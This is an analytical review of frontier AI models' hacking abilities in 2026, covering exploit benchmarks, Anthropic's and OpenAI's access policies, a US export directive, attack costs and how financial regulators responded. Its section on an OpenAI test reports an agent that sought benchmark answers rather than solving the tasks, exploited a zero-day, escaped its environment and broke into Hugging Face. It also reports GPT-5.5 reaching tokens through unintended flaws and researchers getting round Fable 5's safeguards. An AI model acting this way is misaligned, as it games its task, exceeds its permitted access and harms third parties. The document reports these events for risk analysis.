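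Each task in *ExploitGym* gives the model vulnerable software, a description of a known flaw and an input that triggers it. The model has two hours to write an exploit that runs code it should not be able to run, and it proves this by retrieving a hidden token. A second AI system then checks whether the model used the intended flaw or got in another way. Wang, Schiller and colleagues (2026) ran the full set of tasks with standard software defences switched off, then repeated the solved tasks with the defences on.

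| Model | Solved using the intended flaw, defences off | Solved using any flaw, defences off | Still solved using the intended flaw, defences on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 157 | 226 | 45 |
| GPT-5.5 | 120 | 210 | 21 |
| GPT-5.4 | 54 | 65 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15 | 36 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 12 | 18 | 0 |

*When machines attack* includes only the first of these columns in a table, and gives the top two figures as 17% and 13% of the tasks. Crisanto and colleagues do not mention that the defences were off in these tests. With them on, the figures fall to 5% and 2.3%. Software in use normally has at least some of these defences, so the lower figures are a better guide to what an attacker would face.

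In other respects the test understates what the models could do. The benchmark's designers estimate that only 60–70% of the 898 flaws can give an attacker this kind of control, according to *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) by the AI research group Epoch AI. The middle of that range gives about 584 solvable tasks, of which Mythos Preview solved 27% with the defences off. Each model also had only one attempt per task. When the researchers extended the time limit to six hours, Mythos Preview was still solving new tasks well after the second hour.

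Mythos Preview's lead over GPT-5.5 is less secure than it looks from the totals. It nearly disappears if reaching the token by any route counts as success, and GPT-5.5 led 22 to 12 on the Linux tasks, which Wang and colleagues consider an especially important sign of advanced ability. Anthropic ran the Mythos Preview tests itself and gave the model an extra file of instructions that the others did not have. This does not match the statement by Cheng and colleagues that all models had identical prompts. But both models' lead over Opus 4.6, which solved 15 tasks, is far too large for such details to explain.

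These results also depended on special access, because the developers had turned off the safeguards that normally block such requests. When the researchers switched OpenAI's default filters back on, the filters stopped GPT-5.5 before its first action in 88.2% of cases, and it made no progress towards an exploit in the rest. ExploitGym therefore measures what the models can do without those safeguards, and ordinary customers would have got much less out of GPT-5.5 unless they found a way round the filters.

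Another benchmark, ExploitBench, keeps standard defences on and uses 41 old flaws in V8, chosen because experts knew or strongly suspected that attackers could exploit them. Cheng and colleagues report that Mythos Preview gained full control of V8 in 21 cases, and that no other model did so under the same conditions. Anthropic ran its own models, but the benchmark's designers checked the transcripts. ExploitBench gives stronger evidence of a jump in ability than ExploitGym, though it covers only one piece of software.

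Cheng and colleagues also ran a test more directly related to finance, in which models tried to repeat 12 recent attacks on smart contracts (programs that hold and transfer cryptocurrency) in a simulation. Mythos Preview succeeded on all 12 and took a simulated $35 million, about $15 million more than the next best model.

The most important question for banks is how quickly an attacker can turn a new patch into an exploit. A patch contains clues to the flaw it fixes, and anyone who has not installed it remains exposed. Anthropic reported that it gave Mythos Preview 18 recent Firefox patches and the model produced working exploits for eight of the flaws without human help. In a similar test on the core of Microsoft Windows, it produced its first demonstration exploit within 31 minutes, according to Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026). By comparison, the security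 firm Mandiant found in 2020 that 16 of 25 such flaws had taken a month or more to exploit.

Crisanto and colleagues write that the window between discovery and exploitation has shrunk "from weeks to minutes". The Windows result shows that this can happen, but it is the fastest case in a laboratory test. Ten of the 18 Firefox patches yielded no working exploit. An attacker must also find targets, deliver the exploit and avoid detection, as Anthropic acknowledges. Still, the median organisation in Verizon's data took 43 days to fix a flaw fully, and organisations that slow can no longer count on attackers needing a month to write the exploit.

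### Thousands of flaws and few patches

On 22 May, Anthropic announced in *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update on its restricted-access programme, that Mythos Preview had helped to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities of high or critical severity. The update attributes this total to Anthropic and about 50 partners in one place and to the partners alone in another. One partner, the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare, found 2,000 bugs, of which 400 were high or critical. Outsiders cannot check the total because Anthropic is withholding most of the details until users have installed the patches.

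The figures for open-source software are more informative. Anthropic used Mythos Preview to scan more than 1,000 projects. The model reported 23,019 possible flaws and rated 6,202 of them high or critical. By the time of the update, reviewers, mostly from independent security firms, had checked 1,752 of these. They confirmed 1,587 (90.6%) as real and 1,094 (62.4%) as both real and high or critical. If the checked flaws are typical, about 3,900 of the 6,202 are both real and high or critical.

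Fixing the flaws was much slower. Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to the software's maintainers, who had patched 75 of them, or 14%. It was still early in the 90 days that maintainers normally get before a flaw becomes public, and Anthropic may have missed some unannounced patches. But the maintainers, many of them volunteers, were also overloaded. A serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to send its reports more slowly.

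Crisanto and colleagues put the total of 10,000 next to a statement that more than 99% of the vulnerabilities had no patch. The 99% figure comes from an April post by Anthropic and should not be applied to the later total. Anthropic has not published a patching rate for its partners, who can fix their own code without waiting for volunteers. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in a single version of Firefox while testing Mythos Preview.

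Banks that use the software then have to apply each patch. One release from the security company Palo Alto Networks contained more than five times as many patches as usual, and Microsoft expected the number of its own patches to keep growing. Organisations were already falling behind on patching in 2025, so finding more flaws could leave them further behind for a while, even as the software became safer.

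Aldasoro and colleagues found that the number of critical vulnerabilities published rose from about 10 a day in 2022–25 to almost 20 a day between 1 April and 18 May 2026, a large increase but much smaller than some had forecast. They warn that such counts also depend on the size of the software industry and on how many people are looking for flaws.

The BIS paper repeats a CrowdStrike forecast that people will find more vulnerabilities in the next six months than in the last 30 years. At 20 a day, six months would add about 3,600 critical vulnerabilities, compared with roughly 25,000 in 2018–25 alone. The published counts are far below what the forecast implies, but they don't refute it, because publication lags behind discovery.

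### Whether the threat was overstated

By 20 May many security professionals thought governments had overreacted. Isaac Evans, who runs the software security firm Semgrep, told Reuters that Mythos Preview was "a real technical advance" but that the response went beyond what anyone knew about its practical effects. A researcher with early access said AI had been finding more bugs than people could handle "for months if not years", and that the difficult part was confirming the flaws, deciding which were urgent and fixing them without breaking anything.

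In June, security expert Bruce Schneier went further in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* (2026), rejecting the idea that Mythos was better than other models at finding vulnerabilities. He also found it strange that so few of the reported flaws had patches, and criticised Anthropic for asking the public to trust figures it would not explain in detail.

Good evidence supports part of this view. The maintainers of curl, a widely used and heavily checked program for transferring data, had already used several AI scanners on it. Mythos Preview then found only one real flaw in curl, a low-severity one, and raised four false alarms. The start-up AISLE reported that small open models could recognise several of the flaws that Anthropic had used to demonstrate Mythos Preview.

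Epoch AI, which collected these examples, also noted that Anthropic's programme included up to $100 million in free use of its models. More spending on the search for vulnerabilities could explain much of the rise in discoveries. Epoch concluded that Mythos Preview was very good at finding vulnerabilities, but that it probably improved on earlier models mainly by raising fewer false alarms and better judging which flaws were serious.

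The sceptics' case is much weaker on exploits. Epoch combined about fifteen benchmarks, most of them tests of exploit-writing, into one index. On that index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% confidence interval: 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (1 to 5 months). Epoch explained that some people had seen no difference between the two models because they were comparing GPT-5.5 with the early version of Mythos Preview, often on tests that both could nearly complete.

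Some also questioned Anthropic's motives. The Financial Times counted words in the official statements, social media posts and articles of Anthropic, OpenAI and their chief executives. In 2026, about five in every 1,000 of Anthropic's words related to risk, regulation or restrictions, compared with 0.6 for OpenAI, according to *How Anthropic may have talked itself into an AI export ban* (2026), Ars Technica's repost of the analysis. Crisanto and colleagues quote raw totals from the same analysis, such as 336 uses of "risk" by Anthropic and 30 by OpenAI. Raw totals are harder to interpret because one company may have published more.

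Critics accused Anthropic of spreading fear to draw attention to its products. A company can gain from a reputation for having a model too powerful to release. But the Financial Times analysis also reports the accusation that Anthropic's warnings helped bring about a temporary US ban on foreign access to its newest models. If so, the warnings were a costly form of marketing. The word counts don't show whether the warnings were true. AISI's results do not depend on Anthropic's statements, and OpenAI, which talked far less about risk, had a model with similar abilities.

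The practitioners' strongest point was that better exploits do not automatically mean more successful attacks. Cynthia Kaiser, a former senior FBI cyber official, noted that most threats still did not involve AI and that some ransomware attacks already took less than an hour. Anthony Grieco, the chief security officer of the network equipment maker Cisco, said that users needed a lot of computing power and well-designed supporting software to get the most out of Mythos Preview. Nick Adam of the financial company State Street expected that obstacle to disappear "pretty quickly".

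Some of the sceptics' observations also gave reason for concern. The researcher with early access said that Mythos Preview needed less detailed instructions than earlier models, so people with less skill could use it. On 11 May, Google announced what it described as the first known case of a major cybercrime group using AI to discover a zero-day vulnerability, which the group planned to exploit on a large scale.

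The lack of a disaster by 20 May proves little either way. Mythos Preview had been available for only six weeks and to very few organisations, and GPT-5.5 had filters against misuse. Neither side yet had a case in which one of the newest models, without those filters, was used against a real company's systems.

### The OpenAI agent that reached Hugging Face

Such a case occurred by accident in July, during an internal OpenAI test based on ExploitGym. The agent being tested used GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had begun to offer to selected partners in June, and a more capable unreleased model. It was supposed to solve the benchmark's problems but went looking for the answers instead.

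According to *When machines attack*, the agent exploited a zero-day vulnerability in an internal OpenAI service for downloading software, gained higher access rights and reached the internet. It inferred that Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, might hold the solutions. It then used stolen log-in details and further vulnerabilities to run unauthorised code on the systems behind Hugging Face's live service. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, and OpenAI published its own account five days later.

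The damage appears to have been limited. Hugging Face reported that the agent had reached some internal data sets and credentials but had not altered anything on the public side of the platform.

Crisanto and colleagues treat the incident as preliminary evidence that abilities seen in controlled tests can carry over to real systems. That seems right. The incident also partly fills the largest gap in AISI's tests, since Hugging Face was a working company that had not prepared its network for an experiment. But one incident does not show how often such an attempt would succeed or how the agent would have done against a major bank.

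The conditions also differed from those of a public AI product. OpenAI had relaxed its normal safeguards to test the limits of what the models could do, given the agent a lot of computing power, and let it act without approval. A criminal with an ordinary subscription would have had none of these advantages, though a well-funded group could get them all by running a strong open-weight model on its own computers.

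The BIS paper does not see the incident as a sign that the models had developed malicious aims. The ExploitGym results suggest instead that the models were working towards a result by whatever route was available. GPT-5.5 retrieved the hidden token in 210 tasks, but in 90 of them it used a flaw other than the one in its instructions. An agent that works this way can cause harm without any hostile purpose if it has enough time, access and permissions. Crisanto and colleagues therefore advise financial firms to assess the whole system around a model, including the tools and outside systems it can reach. OpenAI recommended releasing models gradually, watching them closely and keeping the ability to pause or withdraw them.

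Hugging Face also used AI defensively, to detect the intrusion and then to work through more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days.

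## April to July 2026: who had access and what an attack cost

A model that finds flaws helps defenders most if they can use it before attackers can. Between April and July 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI mostly decided who could use the strongest models, and for 18 days in June the US government overruled Anthropic.

### Two release policies

Anthropic individually chose the organisations that could use Mythos Preview. When it announced the model on 7 April, it also launched Project Glasswing, a programme for these organisations to find and fix software flaws with it. The 11 launch partners included Microsoft, Google and one bank, JPMorgan Chase. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic donated $4 million to open-source security work and promised to report publicly within 90 days on what it had learned.

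On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations based in more than 15 countries, according to its announcement *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). That brought the total to about 200, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026). The main text of *When machines attack* mistakenly gives the number added, around 150, as the size of the whole expanded programme. The new members included power, water and healthcare organisations, and suppliers whose software many others depend on. Anthropic estimated that for most partners a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

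Choosing partners this way makes sense for shared software, because a patch protects everyone who installs it, including banks that never used the model. This approach doesn't help with programs a bank wrote itself or mistakes in its network setup.

OpenAI released GPT-5.5 to everyone and used identity checks to decide who could do more with it. Its programme for this, Trusted Access for Cyber, began in February, and OpenAI extended it to GPT-5.5 on 7 May. According to OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026), verified defenders get fewer refusals when they review code, analyse malware or check patches, but the safeguards still block requests to steal passwords or attack other people's systems. A smaller group of users, who faced stricter checks, got GPT-5.5-Cyber, which OpenAI trained mainly to refuse less.

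| Model | Who could use it | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview (7 April) | Organisations Anthropic selected | Defensive security work |
| GPT-5.5 (23 April) | The public | Standard safeguards |
| GPT-5.5 with Trusted Access (7 May) | Verified defenders | Fewer refusals for defensive work |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber (7 May) | Selected defenders of critical infrastructure | Fewest refusals, strictest checks |
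| Claude Fable 5 (9 June) | The public | An older model answers most cyber requests |
| Claude Mythos 5 (9 June) | Selected Glasswing partners | Same underlying model as Fable 5, with some safeguards lifted |

OpenAI's policy reached far more defenders. Neowin, a technology news site, put the number of developers in the thousands. But the policy depended on using filters to separate defenders' requests from attackers', and the two often looked the same. Anthropic's first policy depended less on filters but left out nearly everyone. With Fable 5, Anthropic moved towards OpenAI's approach, though its filters were so strict that a bank's security team would have got little extra help from the public version. In October, Anthropic replaced the Glasswing arrangement with three levels of access that security professionals can apply for.

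European officials objected to the first selection. On 21 April the president of Germany's central bank, Joachim Nagel, said all relevant institutions should have access to avoid distorting competition, according to Bloomberg's *Mythos Access Must Be Granted on Level Playing Field, Nagel Says* (2026). His colleague Theurer wanted European governments to officially ask the United States for access, according to The Star's *EU should seek access to Anthropic's Mythos, Bundesbank says* (2026). By mid-May large US banks were hurrying to fix scores of weaknesses that Mythos had found, while euro area banks still had no access. Frank Elderson of the European Central Bank (ECB) told them that lacking access was "not an excuse for inaction", as Insurance Journal (2026) reported.

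The gap was smaller than these complaints suggest. GPT-5.5 had done about as well as the early version of Mythos Preview in the AI Security Institute's tests, and European banks could apply for Trusted Access. Elderson also advised banks to use the AI tools they already had to look for flaws, according to Politis' *ECB Urges Banks To Prepare for AI-Assisted Cyberattacks*. But OpenAI is also an American company, which proved important in June.

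### The export directive of 12 June

On 12 June, three days after Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the US government issued an export control directive ordering the company to stop all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using either model inside or outside the United States. Anthropic complied by switching both models off for everyone, as it announced in *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It later explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time.

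Anthropic's other models kept working. Some early testers, including Cisco and the security firm Dragos, also kept access to Mythos Preview, according to Constantin (2026) in *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order*. Crisanto and colleagues write that Anthropic disabled access for foreign users. The order applied to those users, but American customers lost the two models as well.

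The government acted after learning that researchers at Amazon had found a way round Fable 5's safeguards. The model had identified several vulnerabilities and, in one case, written code to demonstrate an exploit. Anthropic reported that every model it tested, including much weaker ones, could produce the same demonstration. If so, attackers could still get elsewhere whatever the order took away. But Anthropic ran those tests itself and had an interest in getting the order lifted. The government's letter had not explained its concern in detail.

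Access came back in stages. On 26 June, the Commerce Department allowed "certain trusted partners" to use Mythos 5 (Wingrove and Metz, *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*, 2026). These were more than 100 US companies and federal agencies (Bove, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, 2026), and Crisanto and colleagues note that they included banks. On 30 June, the department told Anthropic that Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 no longer needed export licences (Cybersecurity News, *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, 2026).

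Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day with a new filter, which Anthropic said blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. The filter also blocked more harmless coding requests. Mythos 5 took longer to reach users abroad. On 30 June Anthropic was still working with the government to extend access to its other American and international partners, and a week later euro zone banks were still excluded, according to Canepa's *ECB tells banks to bolster AI cyber defences*. The BIS paper's timeline, in which non-US citizens regain both models on 1 July, therefore overstates how complete the return was.

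### Why foreign banks took notice

Banks outside the United States lost little directly, because Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days and most of them had never had access to Mythos. They were more concerned about what could happen next time. According to Fortune (2026), European businesses realised that a foreign government could cut off AI systems they used every day, with "no warning and no appeal".

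Allied governments had little influence either. The UK asked for an exemption and was told there was "zero chance", according to The Next Web's *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026). The EU had to take the matter up with the White House because Anthropic could not restore access by itself. The article describes the EU's cybersecurity agency both as still negotiating for Mythos and as having had access, so it is unclear what the agency lost.

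A writer for the IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists, rejected the idea that Washington had used a "kill switch" against Europe. The writer argued that the government was worried about safety and used export control because it was the only legal tool immediately available, and that the models became unavailable in the United States as well as in France. That is a reasonable account of the motive, but a bank's continuity plan has to cover the outage whatever the motive, and the order in which access returned did favour American organisations.

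Some foreign banks responded by looking for more suppliers, according to *Anthropic curbs and cost fears spur banks to shop around for AI*, an article in the trade publication Risk.net. A second supplier helps if a government singles out one company, but much less if both suppliers are American. On the day the Commerce Department partly relented on Mythos 5, OpenAI, at the administration's request, limited its new GPT-5.6 models to partners the US government had approved.

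In its guidance, the Basel Committee already asks banks to plan how they would replace a supplier or bring a service in-house, which covers part of this problem. But a plan that assumed months of notice would have failed on 12 June. A bank can avoid this particular risk by running an open-weight model on its own computers, where nobody abroad can switch it off.

### The open-weight lag

Open-weight models are attractive to banks because anyone can copy them and run them in private, but this also makes them hard to control. A company that runs a model on its own servers can watch for misuse, filter requests, ban users, repair its safeguards and withdraw the model. Once it publishes the weights, it loses these options for good. It can still train the model to refuse harmful requests before release, but people who have the weights can often undo that training easily. In AISI's *How Far Behind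 the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the safeguards of recent open-weight models hardly interfered with the tests.

The lag between the best closed models and the best open ones therefore gives defenders a head start. AISI's estimate of four to seven months comes mainly from GLM-5.2, which was released in June 2026. Crisanto and colleagues cite this estimate in one footnote. In another, they say DeepSeek V4 lags by about eight months and cite the same AISI post, which does not contain that figure. AISI put DeepSeek V4 Pro five months behind on the narrow tasks. On the 32-step company network, it did worse than a model released seven months earlier.

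AISI's evidence doesn't support forecasting an open-weight equivalent of Mythos Preview between early August and early November 2026, the dates reached by adding four to seven months to 7 April. The closed models in its comparison all came out before the jump in April, and AISI warns that the result does not predict whether open models will repeat it. Anthropic said in June that it expected many other AI companies to have models of this class within 6 to 12 months.

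AISI could not tell whether GLM-5.2 stalled at step 11 of the company network because it lacked the hacking skill for the next step or because it could not keep a long plan going. The difference matters because an attacker may be able to make up for poor planning by using better supporting software or by stepping in at difficult moments.

A newer model soon got past step 11. The Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on 16 July and planned to publish its weights by 27 July. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that, in a joint test by the British institute and its American counterpart, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The leading US models averaged 28.5 steps. Kimi K3's safeguards did not prevent it from attempting the attacks.

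Kimi K3 did much worse at writing exploits. On ExploitBench, the set of 41 flaws in Chrome's V8 component, it never gained full control, while the most capable models did so in 20 cases on average. So the lag depends heavily on the skill. An open model could occasionally take over a small, poorly defended network about three months after Mythos Preview first did, but it still fell well short of the exploit-writing ability that had led Anthropic to restrict access. This suggests that a bank's smaller suppliers will face capable attacks from open-weight models before the bank does.

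### BIS Bulletin No 129

On 20 July, Aldasoro and colleagues published a BIS Bulletin on whether frontier AI favours attackers or defenders. They expected the effect on risk across the financial system to depend on who gets the best tools, who can afford the computing power to run them, and what each side stands to gain. In the meantime, they thought costs would probably favour attackers.

The BIS paper begins by explaining why hacking suits these models so well. An attack follows a known sequence of steps, and each step produces error messages, logs or code that a model can read to tell at once whether the step worked and adjust the next one. Few kinds of work give such quick and clear feedback. Defenders can use the same reasoning to anticipate and detect an intrusion.

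The case for an attacker's advantage rests on numbers. A defender has to protect every system all the time, while an attacker needs only one way in. Suppose, with invented figures, that a bank has 200 systems and each independently has a 1% chance of containing a usable flaw:

- chance of at least one way in: 1 − 0.99^200 ≈ 87%
- chance if the bank halves the risk in every system: 1 − 0.995^200 ≈ 63%

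Even after removing half its flaws, the bank is still more likely than not to have a flaw that an attacker could use to get in. This is why Aldasoro and colleagues think the balance can shift towards attackers even if both sides adopt AI at the same pace. They also expect defenders to spend more on computing as attacks become cheaper and more frequent.

The argument is strongest for the first break-in. Once inside, the attacker has to complete a series of steps unnoticed, and the defender may need to catch only one of them. Good monitoring and a divided network can help the defender regain some of the advantage, which fits the older guidance's assumption that some attacks will get through.

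Their second argument is that firms do too little to find flaws, because the firm that does the work gets only a small part of the benefit. Economists call this an externality. For example, if a flaw in a program that 300 banks use would cost each of them $1,000 in expected losses, and finding it costs $50,000, no single bank would pay for the search, even though it would save them $300,000 in total. Aldasoro and colleagues see this as a reason for authorities and firms to coordinate scanning and share what they find. Project Glasswing did some of this for widely used software, with a private company choosing the participants and paying much of the bill. Aldasoro and colleagues also note that most bug bounty programmes, which pay outside researchers for reporting flaws, are cutting their payments.

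#### The data and their limits

Aldasoro and colleagues counted the critical vulnerabilities (those with a severity score of at least 9 out of 10) listed in a US government database. The average rose from about seven a day in 2018–21 to 10 in 2022–25, then to almost 20 in spring 2026. They write in one place that the number has risen every year and in another that it was broadly stable in 2022–25, which fits the three averages better.

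They link each increase only tentatively to a new wave of AI coding tools, because the software industry has also grown. The latest period, from 1 April to 18 May, covers only 48 days, and few organisations had Mythos Preview during it. Coding tools could raise the count of published flaws by helping people find old flaws or by helping them write new software that contains flaws. Only the first would make systems safer in time, and the count does not distinguish between them.

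Monthly security fixes in the Firefox browser rose sixfold after the announcement of Mythos Preview. This is better evidence that the new tools helped defenders, because Firefox's developers are known to have used the model. Aldasoro and colleagues leave open whether the pace will last or fall once the developers have cleared the backlog. Firefox is also only one product, and it has a well-organised team. The volunteers who maintain much open-source software were struggling to keep up.

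The Bulletin's figures on breaches are weaker. Using Verizon's data, Aldasoro and colleagues report that breaches jumped in 2025 and that a growing share were "fully automated". They acknowledge that the data are incomplete and show more about the type of incident than the tools behind it. Their chart also shows a fall in breaches with a "human element", which in Verizon's reports means that someone on the victim's side played a part, for example by falling for a phishing message. A breach without that element is not necessarily automated, because a human attacker could still have carried it out by hand.

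Aldasoro and colleagues also estimated how each cyber security company's shares normally moved with the Nasdaq 100 index, using data from before the first leak about Mythos in March. They then added up the daily differences between actual and expected returns from 7 April, the day of the announcement. Several companies' shares fell sharply relative to their expected returns. Many observers concluded that investors expected AI to make existing security products obsolete. Aldasoro and colleagues find the fall surprising, since a more dangerous world should increase demand for security. They suggest a more hopeful explanation, in which companies use the new models to defend themselves and buy less security from outside. The chart covers only about a week after the announcement. Under either explanation, share prices reflect the expected profits of security companies, which may have little to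 do with how safe banks are.

The BIS paper first recommends ensuring that defenders get frontier models before attackers do. It also calls for financial firms, central banks and security agencies to work together to speed up repairs and to rehearse attacks that come through a supplier's software or unfold faster than usual. Later, operators of major payment and trading systems could help test new models before release. The paper does not discuss the export directive, which had ended less than three weeks earlier and had shown that a government could cut off defenders' access to a model overnight.

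### What an attack costs

Aldasoro and colleagues estimate that a full attack uses about 100 million tokens. They estimate that this would cost $5,000–10,000 on Mythos Preview, about a fifth of that on models such as Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, and as little as $50–100 on the cheapest models, such as Grok or DeepSeek. *When machines attack* repeats the highest and lowest of these figures in a footnote. But AISI put the cost of a test run of the same size at roughly $85 on Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 on GLM-5.2 and $1.19 on DeepSeek V4-Pro.

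The Bulletin's higher figures appear to come from standard list prices. Mythos Preview cost $25 per million input tokens (what the model reads) and $125 per million output tokens (what it writes). If *s* is the share of output, 100 million tokens cost:

100 × [25 × (1 − *s*) + 125 × *s*] = 2,500 + 10,000*s* dollars

This gives $5,000 when a quarter of the tokens are output and $10,000 when three-quarters are. Both shares are far too high for an AI agent, which reads much more than it writes.

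AISI cannot have calculated its $85 figure for Opus the same way. LLM Stats, a site that compares models, lists Mythos Preview at five times the price of Opus 4.6, so Opus costs $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens. Even if all 100 million tokens were input, they would cost $500 at the normal price, almost six times AISI's figure.

The likely explanation is a discount for text the model has already read. An agent rereads the whole record of its work before each new step. If each step adds 5,000 tokens to that record, the agent has processed about 100 million tokens after 200 steps, but only one million of them were new. Developers can store, or cache, the repeated text, and Anthropic charges a tenth of the normal input price to read it again. For Opus that is $0.50 per million tokens, or $50 for 100 million. The remaining $35 would pay for the new input and the output.

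AISI does not publish how it calculated $85, but at these prices, between about 92% and 99% of the tokens must have been repeated input. With the same mix of tokens, a run on Mythos Preview would cost five times as much as on Opus, or about $425. The Bulletin's estimate is 12 to 24 times as high. Someone with $10,000 could pay for about 23 attempts at $425 each, but only one or two at the Bulletin's estimate.

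Caching probably explains much of the difference for DeepSeek too, but that comparison is less certain because Aldasoro and colleagues do not specify which DeepSeek model they priced. AISI also warns that real costs may vary, because it used the developer's advertised prices but ran the model through another provider.

A successful attack can also cost more than a single run, because a model that gets stuck can use all 100 million tokens, the limit AISI set for each attempt, and still fail. DeepSeek V4-Pro never finished the company network. The newer version of Mythos Preview succeeded in six of ten attempts, so at $425 a run each success would cost about $710 on average. AISI also made a fairer cost comparison, using narrow tasks that both models in a pair always solved. Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task against $6.12 for GLM-5.2, and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 against $0.28 for DeepSeek V4-Pro.

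These figures cover only part of the cost of a crime. AISI's test starts with the attacker already inside the network, and the estimates leave out the cost of choosing a victim, getting in, avoiding detection, and turning stolen data into money. Ordinary criminals also could not buy access to Mythos Preview, so they would have had to get past the safeguards on a public model or use a weaker open one.

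Prices for the strongest models have kept falling. In June, Mythos 5 cost $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, according to the model directory LLM Reference, so the Bulletin's July estimate used the price of a model that already had a cheaper successor. By December the price had fallen to $8 and $40, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* page. At that price, 100 million tokens would cost $1,600–3,200 by the Bulletin's method, or about $136 with the mix implied by AISI's figure.

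## April to August 2026: how financial authorities responded

While Anthropic, OpenAI and the US government were deciding who could use the strongest models, financial authorities had to advise firms that mostly had no access to them. The first responses in the table below came on 24 April, a little over two weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Authorities in all 11 jurisdictions that *When machines attack* covers eventually responded, but none wrote a new binding rule, relying instead on letters, speeches, guidance and task forces.

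| Date (2026) | Authority | Type of act | What it asked of firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 April | South African Reserve Bank | Supervisory communication | Monitor cyber risk continuously and involve boards and senior managers |
| 24 April | Japan's Financial Services Agency | Minister's press conference, public-private group | Patch faster and prepare better for incidents |
| 30 April | Australian Prudential Regulation Authority (APRA) | Supervisory letter | Patch on time, control AI risks and plan for the loss of an AI supplier |
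| 1 May, 4 June | US Federal Reserve | Speech, testimony to Congress | No detailed steps; the message was mainly about supervision |
| 8 May | Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC) | Open letter | Strengthen basic security and discuss the letter at board level |
| 12 May | Germany's BaFin | Speech | Speed up patching |
| 15 May | Bank of England, Financial Conduct Authority and UK Treasury | Joint statement | Act in five areas, from governance to recovery |
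| 21 May | New York Department of Financial Services | Two guidance letters | Consider going beyond the minimum in the state's cyber rules |
| 22 May | Japan's Financial Services Agency and Bank of Japan | Formal request | Take short-term measures against the changed threat |
| Spring | Bank of Spain | Financial stability report | Check new software more carefully and respond faster to flaws |
| 2 June | Hong Kong Monetary Authority (HKMA) | Supervisory circular, task force | Review defences, recovery plans and backups |
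| June | Cross Market Operational Resilience Group (UK) | Voluntary industry guidance | Prepare to fix some flaws within days or hours |
| 7 July | European Central Bank (ECB) | Supervisory letter | Submit an action plan by 31 October |
| 28 July | Monetary Authority of Singapore | Task force with the banks' association | Share information and help to develop guidance |
| 27 August | APRA and ASIC | Findings from industry meetings | Make and test key decisions before an incident |
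| 2026 | Canada's Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions | Two risk bulletins | Give boards timely information about faster threats |

A supervisory letter puts much more pressure on a bank than a speech or a stability report does. The letter does not create law, but the authority that sends it can inspect the bank and enforce the rules that already apply.

Some authorities also changed how they worked. Mark Branson, president of the German supervisor BaFin, announced a new division for "IT spotlight" inspections, which take far less time than full reviews and let BaFin react to recent incidents. The Bank of Spain focused more than most authorities on preventing flaws, asking banks for better quality control when they develop and install software.

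### The United Kingdom

In a statement published by the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) on 15 May, the three British authorities judged that current frontier models already exceeded "what a skilled practitioner could achieve" in cyber security, and were faster, cheaper and able to work on a larger scale. This judgement went further than the AI Security Institute's tests, which had no active defenders. By July the Bank of England was more careful. It acknowledged in its stability report that the tests did not yet show that models could reliably break into well-defended targets, according to a summary by the trade body UK Finance (2026).

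The authorities wanted boards to understand the threat well enough to set priorities, and budgets to reflect the danger of old systems that their makers no longer support. They wanted firms to be able to rank and fix vulnerabilities faster, more often and in larger numbers, while controlling the risk that the fixes cause problems. Firms should know which outside software they rely on, including open-source code, limit what an attacker could reach, and recover quickly. The authorities also suggested checking whether the firm had suitable insurance.

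They added that they did not intend to introduce new expectations. Baker McKenzie's *FCA reinforces supervisory expectations for frontier AI* (2026) warned firms not to dismiss the statement for that reason, because supervisors would now judge existing controls against a more demanding threat. A bank's patching schedule that met a rule in 2025 could therefore fall short of the same rule in 2026.

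The statement contained no patching times. In June, the Cross Market Operational Resilience Group (CMORG), in which financial firms work with the authorities, indicated that firms might need to fix flaws in days, and in some cases hours, rather than weeks, according to A&O Shearman's *CMORG guidance on frontier AI and cyber resilience* (2026). The guidance is voluntary and these times are not deadlines, but a Bank of England official co-chairs the group, so firms have reason to take the guidance as a sign of what supervisors consider good practice.

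The most useful advice concerns decisions that would otherwise delay an urgent fix. Financial Institutions News' *Operational resilience group publishes frontier AI guidance* (2026) lists the recommended controls, which include agreeing on emergency procedures in advance, setting repair targets according to risk, and protecting systems in other ways if they cannot be patched immediately. Firms' statements of risk appetite, which set out how much risk the board will accept, should explicitly support rapid repairs and deal with the effect on services. For example, if a board has already accepted that online banking may go down for an hour to fix a dangerous flaw, staff can start the repair without waiting for a director to approve the outage.

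However, faster decisions do not give a firm more engineers, and Verizon's data suggested that organisations might already be close to the limit of what they could patch in a week. CMORG's answer includes automation, continuous rather than periodic checks, and plans to coordinate the patching of connected systems across the sector. No one had yet tested whether these measures would be enough to cut patching times to days or hours.

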